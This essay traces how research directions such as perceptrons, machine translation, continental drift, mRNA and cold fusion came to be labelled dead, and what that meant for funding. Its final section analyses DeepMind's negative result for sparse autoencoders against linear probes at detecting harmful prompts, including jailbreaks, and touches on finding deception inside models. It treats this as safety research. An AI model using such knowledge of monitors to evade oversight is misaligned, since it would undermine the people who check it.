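| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew about this remedy well before 1969. They could choose the weights by hand for a small problem, but they had no good way to train a network with hidden units, because when the output was wrong, they could not tell which earlier connections to change.

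Minsky and Papert's theorems concern a slightly more elaborate machine than the single unit above, with a grid of input points, a layer of fixed detectors that each take input from some of those points, and an output unit with trainable weights. The theorems depend on limiting how much of the grid each detector can take input from, since a detector with access to the whole grid could compute the answer by itself. The machine needs at least one detector that takes input from every point to tell whether the number of black points is odd or even. XOR is the two-point case of this task. The machine also needs detectors with more and more connections as the grid grows to tell whether a figure is in one piece.

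A version of the second proof follows the same logic as XOR. It starts with a figure in two pieces that is too long for any detector to cover both ends. Redrawing either end in a certain way joins the pieces, but redrawing both leaves two pieces again. For the machine to recognize the joined figures, each change alone must raise the total from below the threshold to above it. Both changes together then raise it further, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure as one piece.

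These proofs are sound, but they do not cover networks with several trained layers. For those networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they added that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review. He wrote that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, so the same failing hardly disqualifies a model of human perception. That answer would not have satisfied an engineer, because an ordinary computer program does both tasks easily, as Minsky and Papert had pointed out. Block's better reply was that the book dealt with the simplest perceptron, which enthusiasts regarded as a first step, and that the abilities of more complex ones were still mostly unexplored. He was right, but this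 left him with little to offer a funder except the prospect of later results.

### From a limited result to an official history

Readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general had failed. Papert admitted in 1988 that "some hostility" lay behind the work, and that he and Minsky had thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. He also wrote that the field had used the book as proof that such networks were "universally bad", although more than half of it was favorable to perceptrons. By then neural networks were back in fashion, so Papert had a reason to stress the favorable part.

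Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, uses "official history" for the common view that the proofs in *Perceptrons* showed no further progress was possible and that researchers had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran argues that this view took hold because symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules, was becoming established at the same time. Its developers had growing access to money and positions, and they benefited from the belief that there was no serious alternative. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history again. Papert, in *One AI or Many?*, mocks the new version as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

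Olazaran's 1991 thesis follows a common rule in the sociology of science that technical superiority can't explain how a controversy ended, because the controversy itself determines what counts as superior. The rule helps him notice how little support there was for the judgment about networks with several layers. But it also keeps him from trying to settle whether giving up was reasonable given the evidence at the time, which is what a funder would want to know. His interviews with the people who paid for the work help answer that question anyway.

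A small number of researchers, a larger share of them in Europe than before, kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Some of them met near San Diego in 1979, and in 1986 two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing* brought the subject back to the center of AI. The volumes included back-propagation, a method that passes the error at the output backward through the network to work out how much to change each weight. It isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, so it is not the "powerful convergence theorem" that Minsky and Papert had said somebody might discover. But it trains networks with hidden units well enough to be useful, and today's language models depend on it.

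### The Lighthill report

Sir James Lighthill was famous for his work on the mathematics of fluids. Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked him to review AI to help the council decide which funding requests to grant. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill describes his survey as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to people in the field.

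Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, or machines for practical jobs. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system, including work on neural networks. Category B was meant to bridge the two, and consisted largely of building robots and general problem-solving programs. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill expected category A to become ordinary engineering within 25 years, category C to merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers to abandon category B.

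His main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. When a program solves problems by trying out sequences of steps, the number of sequences it has to consider multiplies with each step it looks ahead. With about 30 possible moves in each chess position, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences of four moves, and about 656 billion sequences of eight. A computer 30 times as fast can look only one move further ahead in the same time. Programs could avoid some of the search with rules of thumb, but people had to write these separately for each kind of problem, so a program that did well at one task was of little help with the next.

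The council published the survey as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), together with replies by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, the computer scientist Roger Needham, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie, who both worked on AI at Edinburgh. Sutherland defended category B as basic research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behavior. In the United States, John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the three categories left out what AI researchers mainly did, which was to study how to solve problems, independently of any application and of how animals or people do it. Lighthill had defined category B as work that was neither useful nor about the brain, so he was bound to find little value in it. McCarthy's objection is fair for much of the field, but it does not reduce the combinatorial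 explosion that Lighthill described.

The report appeared alongside objections to its verdict, which is an unusually good way to present a verdict. British funders still made cuts, mainly to robotics. Funders in the United States also cut robotics. Olazaran connects those cuts with the report, though American agencies had their own reasons by then.

The British government resumed funding AI research in the early 1980s through its Alvey program. It was responding to a ten-year, $850 million computing project that Japan had started in October 1981, with AI as a central part. The United States responded with programs of its own. The AI products companies were buying then were expert systems, which rely on large amounts of knowledge about one narrow subject. They succeeded partly because they didn't depend on the general methods Lighthill had criticized.

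Lighthill's forecast for category B was wrong, since researchers never abandoned it. In 1997, a year before his 25 years were up, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. It relied on special-purpose chips and chess knowledge that experts had put in by hand, so Lighthill was partly right about what was holding chess research back. Twenty years later, programs that used neural networks to guide their search taught themselves to play several games at a high level.

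### Was the money already disappearing?

These cases differ in whether funders were leaving anyway. Where they were, the case is weaker evidence for the usual moral that confident critics killed good ideas.

Several machine translation projects had ended before ALPAC reported. The universities of Washington and Michigan stopped theirs in 1962, and the Georgetown project, whose system the committee criticized, had no funding after 1963. But the grants listed in ALPAC's appendix show no general decline by the time the committee started work. New NSF grants rose from about $1 million in 1962 to $1.5 million in 1964. The Air Force's spending varied, from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962 and just over $2 million in 1964. Spending by all the agencies totaled about $3.9 million for 1964, more than for any earlier year. The figures for 1965 are much lower, but the list stops partway through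 that year, and some agencies may have been waiting for the committee's advice.

The totals should be read with some caution, because Hutchins estimates that up to two thirds of the Air Force grants may have paid for computer equipment. Even so, they make it hard to argue that ALPAC merely confirmed a decline.

Neural networks were in decline before *Perceptrons* appeared. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network project in 1966. It hired a former student of Minsky's to teach its members the main programming language of symbolic AI, and then built a mobile robot. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, another leader of the early neural network research, had successfully applied a learning rule from that research to antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger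 sums "well before" the book.

Science policy also changed. Growth in US research spending slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's budget for 1970, required military research to have a direct military use. At a tribute to Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, a senior colleague from Cornell blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants.

Minsky and Papert's influence began before their book was published. People in the field knew many of their arguments by the mid-1960s, and Minsky had consulted for the Stanford Research Institute group. The book may have mattered more later, when it gave students and funders a reason not to return to perceptron research. In 1981 Minsky said that it had "put a stop" to papers on perceptrons, and he regretted that he and Papert had left no easy problems for beginners.

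In Britain, the Science Research Council asked an outsider for an opinion, which suggests that it was already unsure about AI. That is weaker evidence than a series of budget figures, and it doesn't show what the council would have done without the survey.

### Blocked or refuted

Critics would also have done less harm if the work could not have succeeded at the time. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the general argument in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its day rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that does not suit them can look like a failure. Her main example is neural networks, which need enormous numbers of simple calculations that can run side by side. Standard twentieth-century computers were built to work through instructions one after another.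 Neural networks became widely successful around 2012, after researchers began running them on graphics processors, which were designed for video games and do many calculations at once.

Olazaran's history fits this argument. Symbolic AI suited the digital computer and grew along with it, while the early neural network machines relied partly on analog technology, which was losing out by 1965. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought more money would not have helped, because "the means of implementation were not there". The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen about tenfold every five years. At that rate, a calculation that cost $100 in 1986 would have cost about $1 million in 1966. A commenter on *The perceptron controversy* argues that engineers could have built special circuit boards for neural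 networks decades earlier, but that the silicon would probably have been unaffordable.

So nobody in the 1960s could have built a neural network that recognized ordinary photographs or translated Russian. Hardware does not explain everything, though, because computers of the time could have trained small networks. The XOR network above has five weights and two thresholds. Training it by back-propagation, with smooth curves replacing the sharp thresholds, might take a few thousand passes through the four cases, or roughly a million arithmetic operations. A large computer of the mid-1960s could have done that in seconds or minutes. Engineers working on rocket and aircraft control were already using closely related mathematics.

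"Blocked" was therefore the right label, but the research lacked two different things, computing power and a training method. Nobody could buy enough computing power at any price, so Yovits's reluctance to pay for a large machine looks sensible. A few mathematicians with modest grants could have worked on the training method, which Minsky and Papert had themselves called an important problem. A funder who read "blocked" with those two reasons attached could have refused the machine and paid the mathematicians, whereas one who read "refuted" had no reason to pay the mathematicians.

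A similar obstacle blocked machine translation. Statistical methods learn from millions of words of machine-readable translated text. In 1966, according to ALPAC, keyboard operators usually had to produce such text by copying print onto punched cards or tape.

People can also be wrong about what is blocking a line of work. Yngve wrote that translation had run into a "semantic barrier" and that machines would translate adequately only when they could understand the text. The statistical systems of the 1990s made progress by counting which words and phrases tended to correspond, without anything Yngve would have called understanding. A funder who had listed machine translation as "blocked until machines understand language" would have had no reason to reconsider it when paired texts became available.

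## How often abandoned ideas return in other sciences

Geologists who rejected continental drift in the 1920s could also name the obstacle, which was that no known force seemed strong enough to move a continent. Forty years later, drift was part of the standard theory of the earth. Famous comebacks like continental drift, neural networks and machine translation show what has to change before an abandoned idea can succeed, and counts of neglected papers give some idea of how often such ideas return.

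### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, which broke into pieces that drifted apart. Geologists then had two main theories. In one, the earth was shrinking as it cooled, and whole continents had collapsed to become sea floor. In the other, continents and oceans had stayed where they first formed.

Wegener could explain several observations that were problems for both theories. Similar fossils and living species were found on opposite sides of the oceans, including earthworms and snails that could hardly have crossed. Mountain belts and coal fields seemed to stop at one coast and continue on another. Glaciers had once covered parts of South Africa and Australia while other regions were warm, which makes sense if the continents have changed latitude. Supporters of the shrinking-earth theory explained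 the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk. But studies of gravity indicated that continents float on denser material, so a land bridge could not sink into it. The discovery that radioactive decay heats the earth also undermined the idea that the earth was steadily cooling.

Wegener suggested that the earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along. Both forces exist, but they are about a million times too weak. Harold Jeffreys, a leading opponent, added that earthquake waves travel through the earth's interior as they would through a rigid solid. Wegener answered that the same material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under pressure over geological time. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism, in which slow currents in the rock below, driven by radioactive heat, carry the continents. Jeffreys admitted that this made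 drift physically possible, though he still thought it very unlikely.

Oreskes argues in *Continental Drift* that geologists, especially in the United States, rejected drift because it conflicted with their earlier commitments. American geologists believed that good research weighed several hypotheses against the observations, and Wegener seemed to be promoting just one. Drift also conflicted with a model of the floating crust that American surveyors had used with great success, and with the habit of inferring the past from present conditions. Oreskes calls the common textbook explanation, that drift had no mechanism, false, since many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, and the convection currents he proposed are now part of the accepted theory. If Oreskes is right, a "no mechanism" label would have been out of date by about 1931 and would have hidden most of the reasons people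 didn't work on drift.

New measurements revived the idea of continental drift. Some rocks preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field when they formed, and in the 1950s British geophysicists used them to show that the continents had moved relative to one another. The American geologist Harry Hess then proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outward and sinks at deep trenches. This removed a large part of the problem with Wegener's version, because the continents would travel with the crust instead of having to plow through it.

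Hess's idea led to a clear test. The earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so if sea floor forms continuously at a ridge, its rocks should carry parallel stripes of alternating magnetic direction. The US Navy had been funding sea floor surveys for military reasons, and by 1966 researchers had found the stripes in the data. Wegener had no such data. He had tried to measure Greenland's movement directly, but continents move only 3 to 10 centimeters a year, and his results were within his margin of error.

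In *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, Šešelja asks whether the early critics were rational. She and the philosopher Erik Weber base their answer on Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. They argue that a theory worth pursuing must explain something important, be at least as unified and as well connected to established knowledge as its main rival, and offer a way to work on its own major problems.

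Šešelja and Weber find that continental drift met all three conditions by the mid-1920s and kept improving. In 1923, for example, the South African geologist Alexander du Toit went to South America to compare its rocks with those at home. They were so similar that he thought the two coasts must once have been no more than 400 to 800 kilometers apart. Šešelja and Weber conclude that geologists could rationally refuse to accept drift, but not dismiss it as unworthy of further work. Some geologists dismissed it for decades. In 1944, the American geologist Bailey Willis published an article calling drift a fairy tale.

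The distinction is useful, but the test may be too easy to pass. Šešelja did not apply it to the rival theories and says they may have been worth pursuing too. The test also ignores costs, so it would be little help to a funder who could fund only one of three theories. Pellegrini disputes such rationalist accounts altogether and explains the debate by geologists' differing styles of thought.

### Messenger RNA

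Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. In principle, doctors could give patients mRNA for a useful protein, and the patients' cells would make that protein. But mRNA breaks down quickly, and the immune system treats synthetic mRNA as a sign of infection and responds with inflammation.

The biochemist Katalin Karikó worked on mRNA for years at the University of Pennsylvania with little support. WIRED's *How mRNA went from a scientific backwater to a pandemic crusher* reports that her grant applications were rejected and that an attempt to raise venture capital in New York failed. Potential backers thought the work was too novel or that the human body would not allow mRNA vaccines to work, according to Salon (2021). The university demoted Karikó in 1995 because her superiors considered the research unproductive, according to Times Higher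 Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*.

Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman solved the inflammation problem by changing mRNA's building blocks, called nucleosides. Natural RNA often contains chemically modified nucleosides, but synthetic mRNA did not. They made mRNA with various modified nucleosides and tested how immune cells responded. According to Advanced Science News' *Pioneers in Science*, changing the building block uracil had a particularly strong effect. *Nature* rejected the work without sending it to reviewers, and another journal published it in 2005. Two of the main COVID-19 vaccines use a modification of this type, and Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

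The mRNA that skeptics knew did cause inflammation, but they wrongly assumed that nobody could change the molecule. Labeling the idea "blocked by inflammation" would have pointed researchers to the right experiment. However, people were slow to notice when the obstacle was gone. In 2013, eight years after the inflammation problem was solved, the university refused to put Karikó back on the path to a permanent position, and she left for the company BioNTech. A label that names an obstacle is therefore useful only if somebody keeps checking whether the obstacle is still there.

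This was only loosely a revival, because Karikó never stopped working on the idea. Much of the support it lacked would have gone to a handful of people, so it could easily have disappeared.

### Cold fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, but it normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had achieved fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They used an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen, and reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect reliably, and within months most scientists had dismissed it.

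Google later spent about $10 million on a new investigation of cold fusion by researchers at several universities and laboratories. They wanted to find out whether scientists had dropped the subject too early, and they found no evidence of cold fusion (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*).

The team wrote that continued skepticism was justified but that ruling out the effect entirely would take more work. Some earlier experimenters had detected extra heat only when they packed palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* explains that this state is unstable and that researchers struggle to maintain it long enough for reliable measurements.

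Defenders of cold fusion can always use Duhem's argument and say that the experimenters did not create the right conditions. But this defense has become very weak after thirty years without an experiment that others can reliably repeat. Wegener's critics disputed his explanation of the matching fossils but agreed that the fossils matched, whereas supporters of cold fusion have not established that there is an effect to explain.

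The retest still led to nine peer-reviewed papers on other matters, and the team had argued from the start that the behavior of hydrogen inside palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion was not real. Ball thinks a later paper in *Nature* vindicated the team on that point. The fusion in that experiment came from firing deuterium at the metal, which physicists already knew could work, so the result did not revive the 1989 claim. The label "cold fusion is dead" was correct for that claim, but it may also have discouraged people from studying the materials.

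### Why famous comebacks mislead

Two revivals and one failure do not mean that two thirds of abandoned ideas return, because people who write about revivals usually start with a success and trace it back to the years of neglect. They seldom hear of ideas that researchers retried without success or never retried. Judging a whole group by the members that succeeded is called survivorship bias.

Stories of rejected ideas that later proved right also get exaggerated as they are retold. The Slate Star Codex post *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) examines the first ten cases on a popular list of scientists whom the establishment supposedly ridiculed and later had to accept, and finds the list's claims unconvincing on the whole.

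Measuring how often abandoned ideas return requires a list of ideas chosen without regard to how they turned out. Such a list is hard to make for research directions, because people don't agree on where one ends and the next begins. Databases of scientific papers come closer, because they also include forgotten papers.

### Sleeping beauties

Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if others ignore it for years and then start citing it heavily. Earlier studies identified these papers using fixed thresholds, such as a maximum number of citations in the first ten years. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure without thresholds and applied it to about 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, published over more than a century, each with at least one citation.

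Their "beauty coefficient", B, compares a paper's citations with a straight line. Let cₜ be the number of citations in year t after publication, and let tₘ be the year with the most citations, cₘ. The line runs from the citations in the first year, c₀, to the peak, so its height in year t is

ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/tₘ

For each year up to the peak, they take the gap between the line and the actual citations, divide it by the citations that year (or by 1 if there were none), and add up the results:

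B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, tₘ

If a paper's citations peak in the first year, B is zero. Two invented papers both peak at eight citations in year 4.

| Year | Height of line | Late paper: citations | Late paper: added to B | Early paper: citations | Early paper: added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
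| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 11 | 15 | 2.5 |

The late paper scores higher although it has fewer citations overall. B is much larger when a paper gets few citations for many years and then reaches a high peak. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on how substances in solution stick to surfaces, which attracted little attention until 2002.

Ke and colleagues found that the scores form a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. They conclude that late recognition is "not exceptional", meaning that no natural cutoff separates it from ordinary delay. The great majority of papers still have low scores.

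Studies with fixed thresholds give actual rates, which are low. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, only 52, or about 1 in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of becoming a sleeping beauty at about 1 in 1,000 for medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years. Much of the difference could come from the definitions. For example, the medical study allowed a few early citations, while the physics figure leaves out any paper whose citations rose only in its tenth year.

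None of these studies counts refuted ideas that came back. Many of the top sleeping beauties introduced a method or a formula that nobody had disproved and few people needed yet. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide became popular around 2007, when materials scientists wanted it for work on graphene. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until researchers who wrote software for finding groups in networks adopted it as a standard test.

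Citation counts can also miss revivals. Geologists discussed Wegener's theory of continental drift widely while they were rejecting it, so it was never dormant by this measure. When an idea returns, researchers may cite the new work and ignore the old. And a paper can collect citations because it is wrong, as the cold fusion announcement did.

Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. If abandoned research directions follow the same pattern, specialists in a field are badly placed to predict which of its neglected ideas someone will want, and so is a tool that reads only their papers.

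### What journals turn away

Journal editors sort papers under pressure, much as funders sort research directions, and researchers can check some of the editors' decisions years later. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals about ten years earlier. The journals published 62 of them, another 757 appeared elsewhere, and 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition. Papers that reviewers had liked better generally received more citations, so the reviewers' judgment had some predictive value, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers.

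This is less bad than it sounds, because if the journals had drawn their 62 papers at random from the 819 eventually published, they would still have had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing all 14. Editors rejected 12 of the 15 most cited papers (80%) without sending them to reviewers, but they did the same to 77% of all the manuscripts. For the most cited papers, then, the results look about the same as random selection. That is still unimpressive, because the accepted papers had the advantage of appearing in famous journals, which tends to raise citations. Fiona Godlee, then the editor of *The BMJ*, one of the three journals, replied that editors may reject an excellent paper because it does not suit their readers.

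Paine and Fox (2018) found fewer mistakes in a larger study, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, which asked authors in ecology about the history of 10,580 published papers. Only 3.8% of rejected papers went on to get more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. This figure probably understates the editors' mistakes, since rejected papers appear later and usually in less prominent journals, both of which can reduce their citations. The survey also left out papers that were never published. The editors did less well on another measure, as 9.2% of rejected papers ended up in the top tenth of the journal that finally published them, close to the 10% expected of papers in general.

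Rejection by one journal is also a much milder decision than labeling a research direction dead. In the medical study, authors published 80% of the rejected manuscripts elsewhere, because another editor could disagree with the first. A research direction has no similar second chance if its few possible funders all rely on the same label.

### From papers to research directions

Going by these numbers, most neglected work seems to stay neglected, and experts seem better at removing weak work than at spotting the best. The numbers do not measure the chance that another try at a particular abandoned direction would be worthwhile. Estimates also depend on whether the unit is a paper or a whole direction. If each of 50 papers in a direction independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of waking up, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 4.9% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), almost fifty times as high. This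 calculation only illustrates how much the choice of unit can matter, because papers in a direction are not independent and one popular paper would not revive the whole direction.

Abandoned research directions may return more or less often than papers do. An abandoned direction should be more promising than a typical uncited paper, because somebody once thought it was worth years of work, while most uncited papers never had any supporters. On the other hand, researchers may have tested the direction and seen it fail, while few people ever tested the uncited papers. The available counts also miss good ideas that nobody retried, so they probably understate how many ideas are wrongly labeled dead.

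Even a correct average would be of limited use to a funder. At odds of 1 in 1,000, retesting ideas at random pays only if a success is worth more than 1,000 times the cost of a test, but a funder can look at the evidence for each idea. By the 1930s, a funder could have seen that continental drift explained facts that rival theories handled poorly, and that its supporters had proposed a mechanism others could investigate. After 2005, a funder interested in mRNA could have read that the main objection had an answer. Neither could have known that the idea would succeed, but both had better reason to make a modest grant than the average suggests, and better reason than anyone had to fund cold fusion.

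## Sparse autoencoders: what a negative result showed and how it was repeated

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had done worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests. The team said it would mostly work on other things for a while. SAEs had been the most fashionable tool in interpretability research for about a year and a half. People in the field were later saying that SAEs don't work, although the team had not written that and they could have checked its evidence.

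### How an SAE works

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers think the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers. On this view, each concept is a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, and the directions overlap.

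An SAE is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and its decoder uses the features to rebuild the activations as x̂:

z = f(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dz + d

The function f sets weak features to zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts A, a, D and d to keep this sum small:

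‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The squared term is the error in reconstructing the activations, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a model with 2,304 activations per token, and let between 80 and 320 features be active at a time.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with values (3, 4), and an SAE had three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activations exactly as either 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training favors the second because SAEs are trained to use few features. If the model had combined two separate concepts, the SAE would rebuild the activations perfectly but with the wrong feature.

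Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should find. Afterwards, a person or, more often, another language model reads the passages that most activate a feature and labels the feature. Researchers can also turn a feature up while the model is running, which they call steering. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga recalls that when Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model talked about the bridge constantly.

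The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would produce a complete and accurate list of the concepts inside a model, which people could search for signs of deception. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so it was hard to know whether the work was making progress.

### DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with such ambitious tasks, they should already be useful for something. They looked for a task that people cared about for other reasons and on which SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of these prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safety training. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

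The simple method was a linear probe, which scores a prompt by a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights from labeled examples. An SAE probe does the same with only one or a few of the SAE's features. The team expected the linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and thought a probe that relied on a few meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

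The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and held back another 1,014 of the same kind. To test performance on unfamiliar data, they used an out-of-distribution set of 3,850 examples from other collections, including two jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some prompts contained harmful text within a harmless request. In the training data, one such request was to count the words in the text. In the out-of-distribution set, the requests were to repeat the text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words.

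The team measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where it misranked roughly one pair in a thousand.

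The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. Probes with a single feature could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on familiar prompts, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and these scored up to 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstructions had therefore lost some information the task needed.

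The post's opening summary is a little harsher than its detailed results. The summary describes single-feature probes as much worse than the linear probe, but in the detailed results the best one came close in some cases. With five or more features, only a small gap remained.

SAEs also helped the team fix the test. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it separated them well because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar accidental differences from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. They noted that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs.

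### Why the team moved on

Smith and colleagues wrote that the result by itself was "disheartening but not enough to pivot on." Other researchers had recently found that SAEs did no better than simpler methods at probing, steering, or making a model forget dangerous knowledge. SAEs also had known flaws. For instance, weakly active features often made no sense, and a feature for a general concept sometimes failed to activate because a more specific feature activated instead. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks, and the team thought a real breakthrough would have made good uses easier to find.

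They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. But they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and did not think everyone else should stop working on them. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behavior in models. They also warned that it was extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones, and mentioned a recent design that had reduced the absorption problem.

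### Marks and Nanda on what the test tested

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE, one that broke the activations into exactly the model's own concepts, might have lost. A classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might still do no better on unfamiliar prompts than one that used everything in the activations. Marks thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that this is not a claim about SAEs. The software had also picked the features automatically. Marks would have found the test fairer if people had used their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe could use.

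Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that the experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of plan, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. Nanda still counted it against SAEs, because people care about detecting harmful intent, and SAEs are less useful if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

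Marks replied that some of the evidence counted against interpretability as a whole. People learn nothing about the model from a linear probe that works only as a classifier, so its success suggests that the task may not require understanding the model. Marks also agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

Marks has the better argument about what the experiment can prove. The prediction it tested depended on the assumption that fewer concepts mean better generalization, and Smith and colleagues admitted in the post that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should perform better. Nanda's argument is stronger for someone choosing a method for monitoring prompts, who can use the linear probe without knowing why the SAE did worse.

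### How people retold the result

agarriga reports meeting people who say that SAEs "don't work" and imply that it would be better to work on something else. agarriga calls this an overcorrection, while admitting that SAEs had been no help in agarriga's own research. These conversations are one person's experience, so they don't show how common the verdict is, and SAEs had other critics whom these people may have had in mind.

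Even agarriga's friendly account is harsher than the original. According to agarriga, the DeepMind team wrote that they were stopping work on SAEs and switching to probes. The team had given basic SAE research a lower priority "for the moment", kept SAEs as a tool, and named other plans, such as comparing models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Seven months later, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, explained how to train and use SAEs.

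Longterm Wiki's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* is a machine-written page last edited on January 30, 2026. Its three-sentence summary reports that SAEs did worse than simple probes "on downstream tasks", meaning practical uses.

| Point in the DeepMind post | In the wiki's short summary? | In the wiki's full page? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent | Yes, but without naming the task | Yes |
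| This result alone would not have changed the team's plans | No | No |
| SAEs are not useless, and other people can reasonably work on them | No | No |
| SAEs helped to find faults in the data | No | Yes |
| The team might return to SAEs | No | Yes |
| Fixable flaws are hard to tell from fundamental ones | No | No |
| The field has probably invested too much in SAEs | No | No |

The claims in the three-sentence summary are accurate, but it is too short to include every qualification. Its plural "tasks" probably comes from the post's title. The full page has more room but still cuts a quotation badly. Smith and colleagues wrote in one sentence that SAEs are not useless, that people should not all stop working on them, and that SAEs will not be a game changer. The page quotes only the last of these points.

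The page grades SAEs B, for "high potential" that is still "unproven for operational safety applications", and recommends more investment, so it does not call them dead. But it omits the DeepMind team's view that the field had already invested too much. Funders could therefore get different impressions depending on whether they read only the summary, which reports a failed test, or only the recommendation to spend more.

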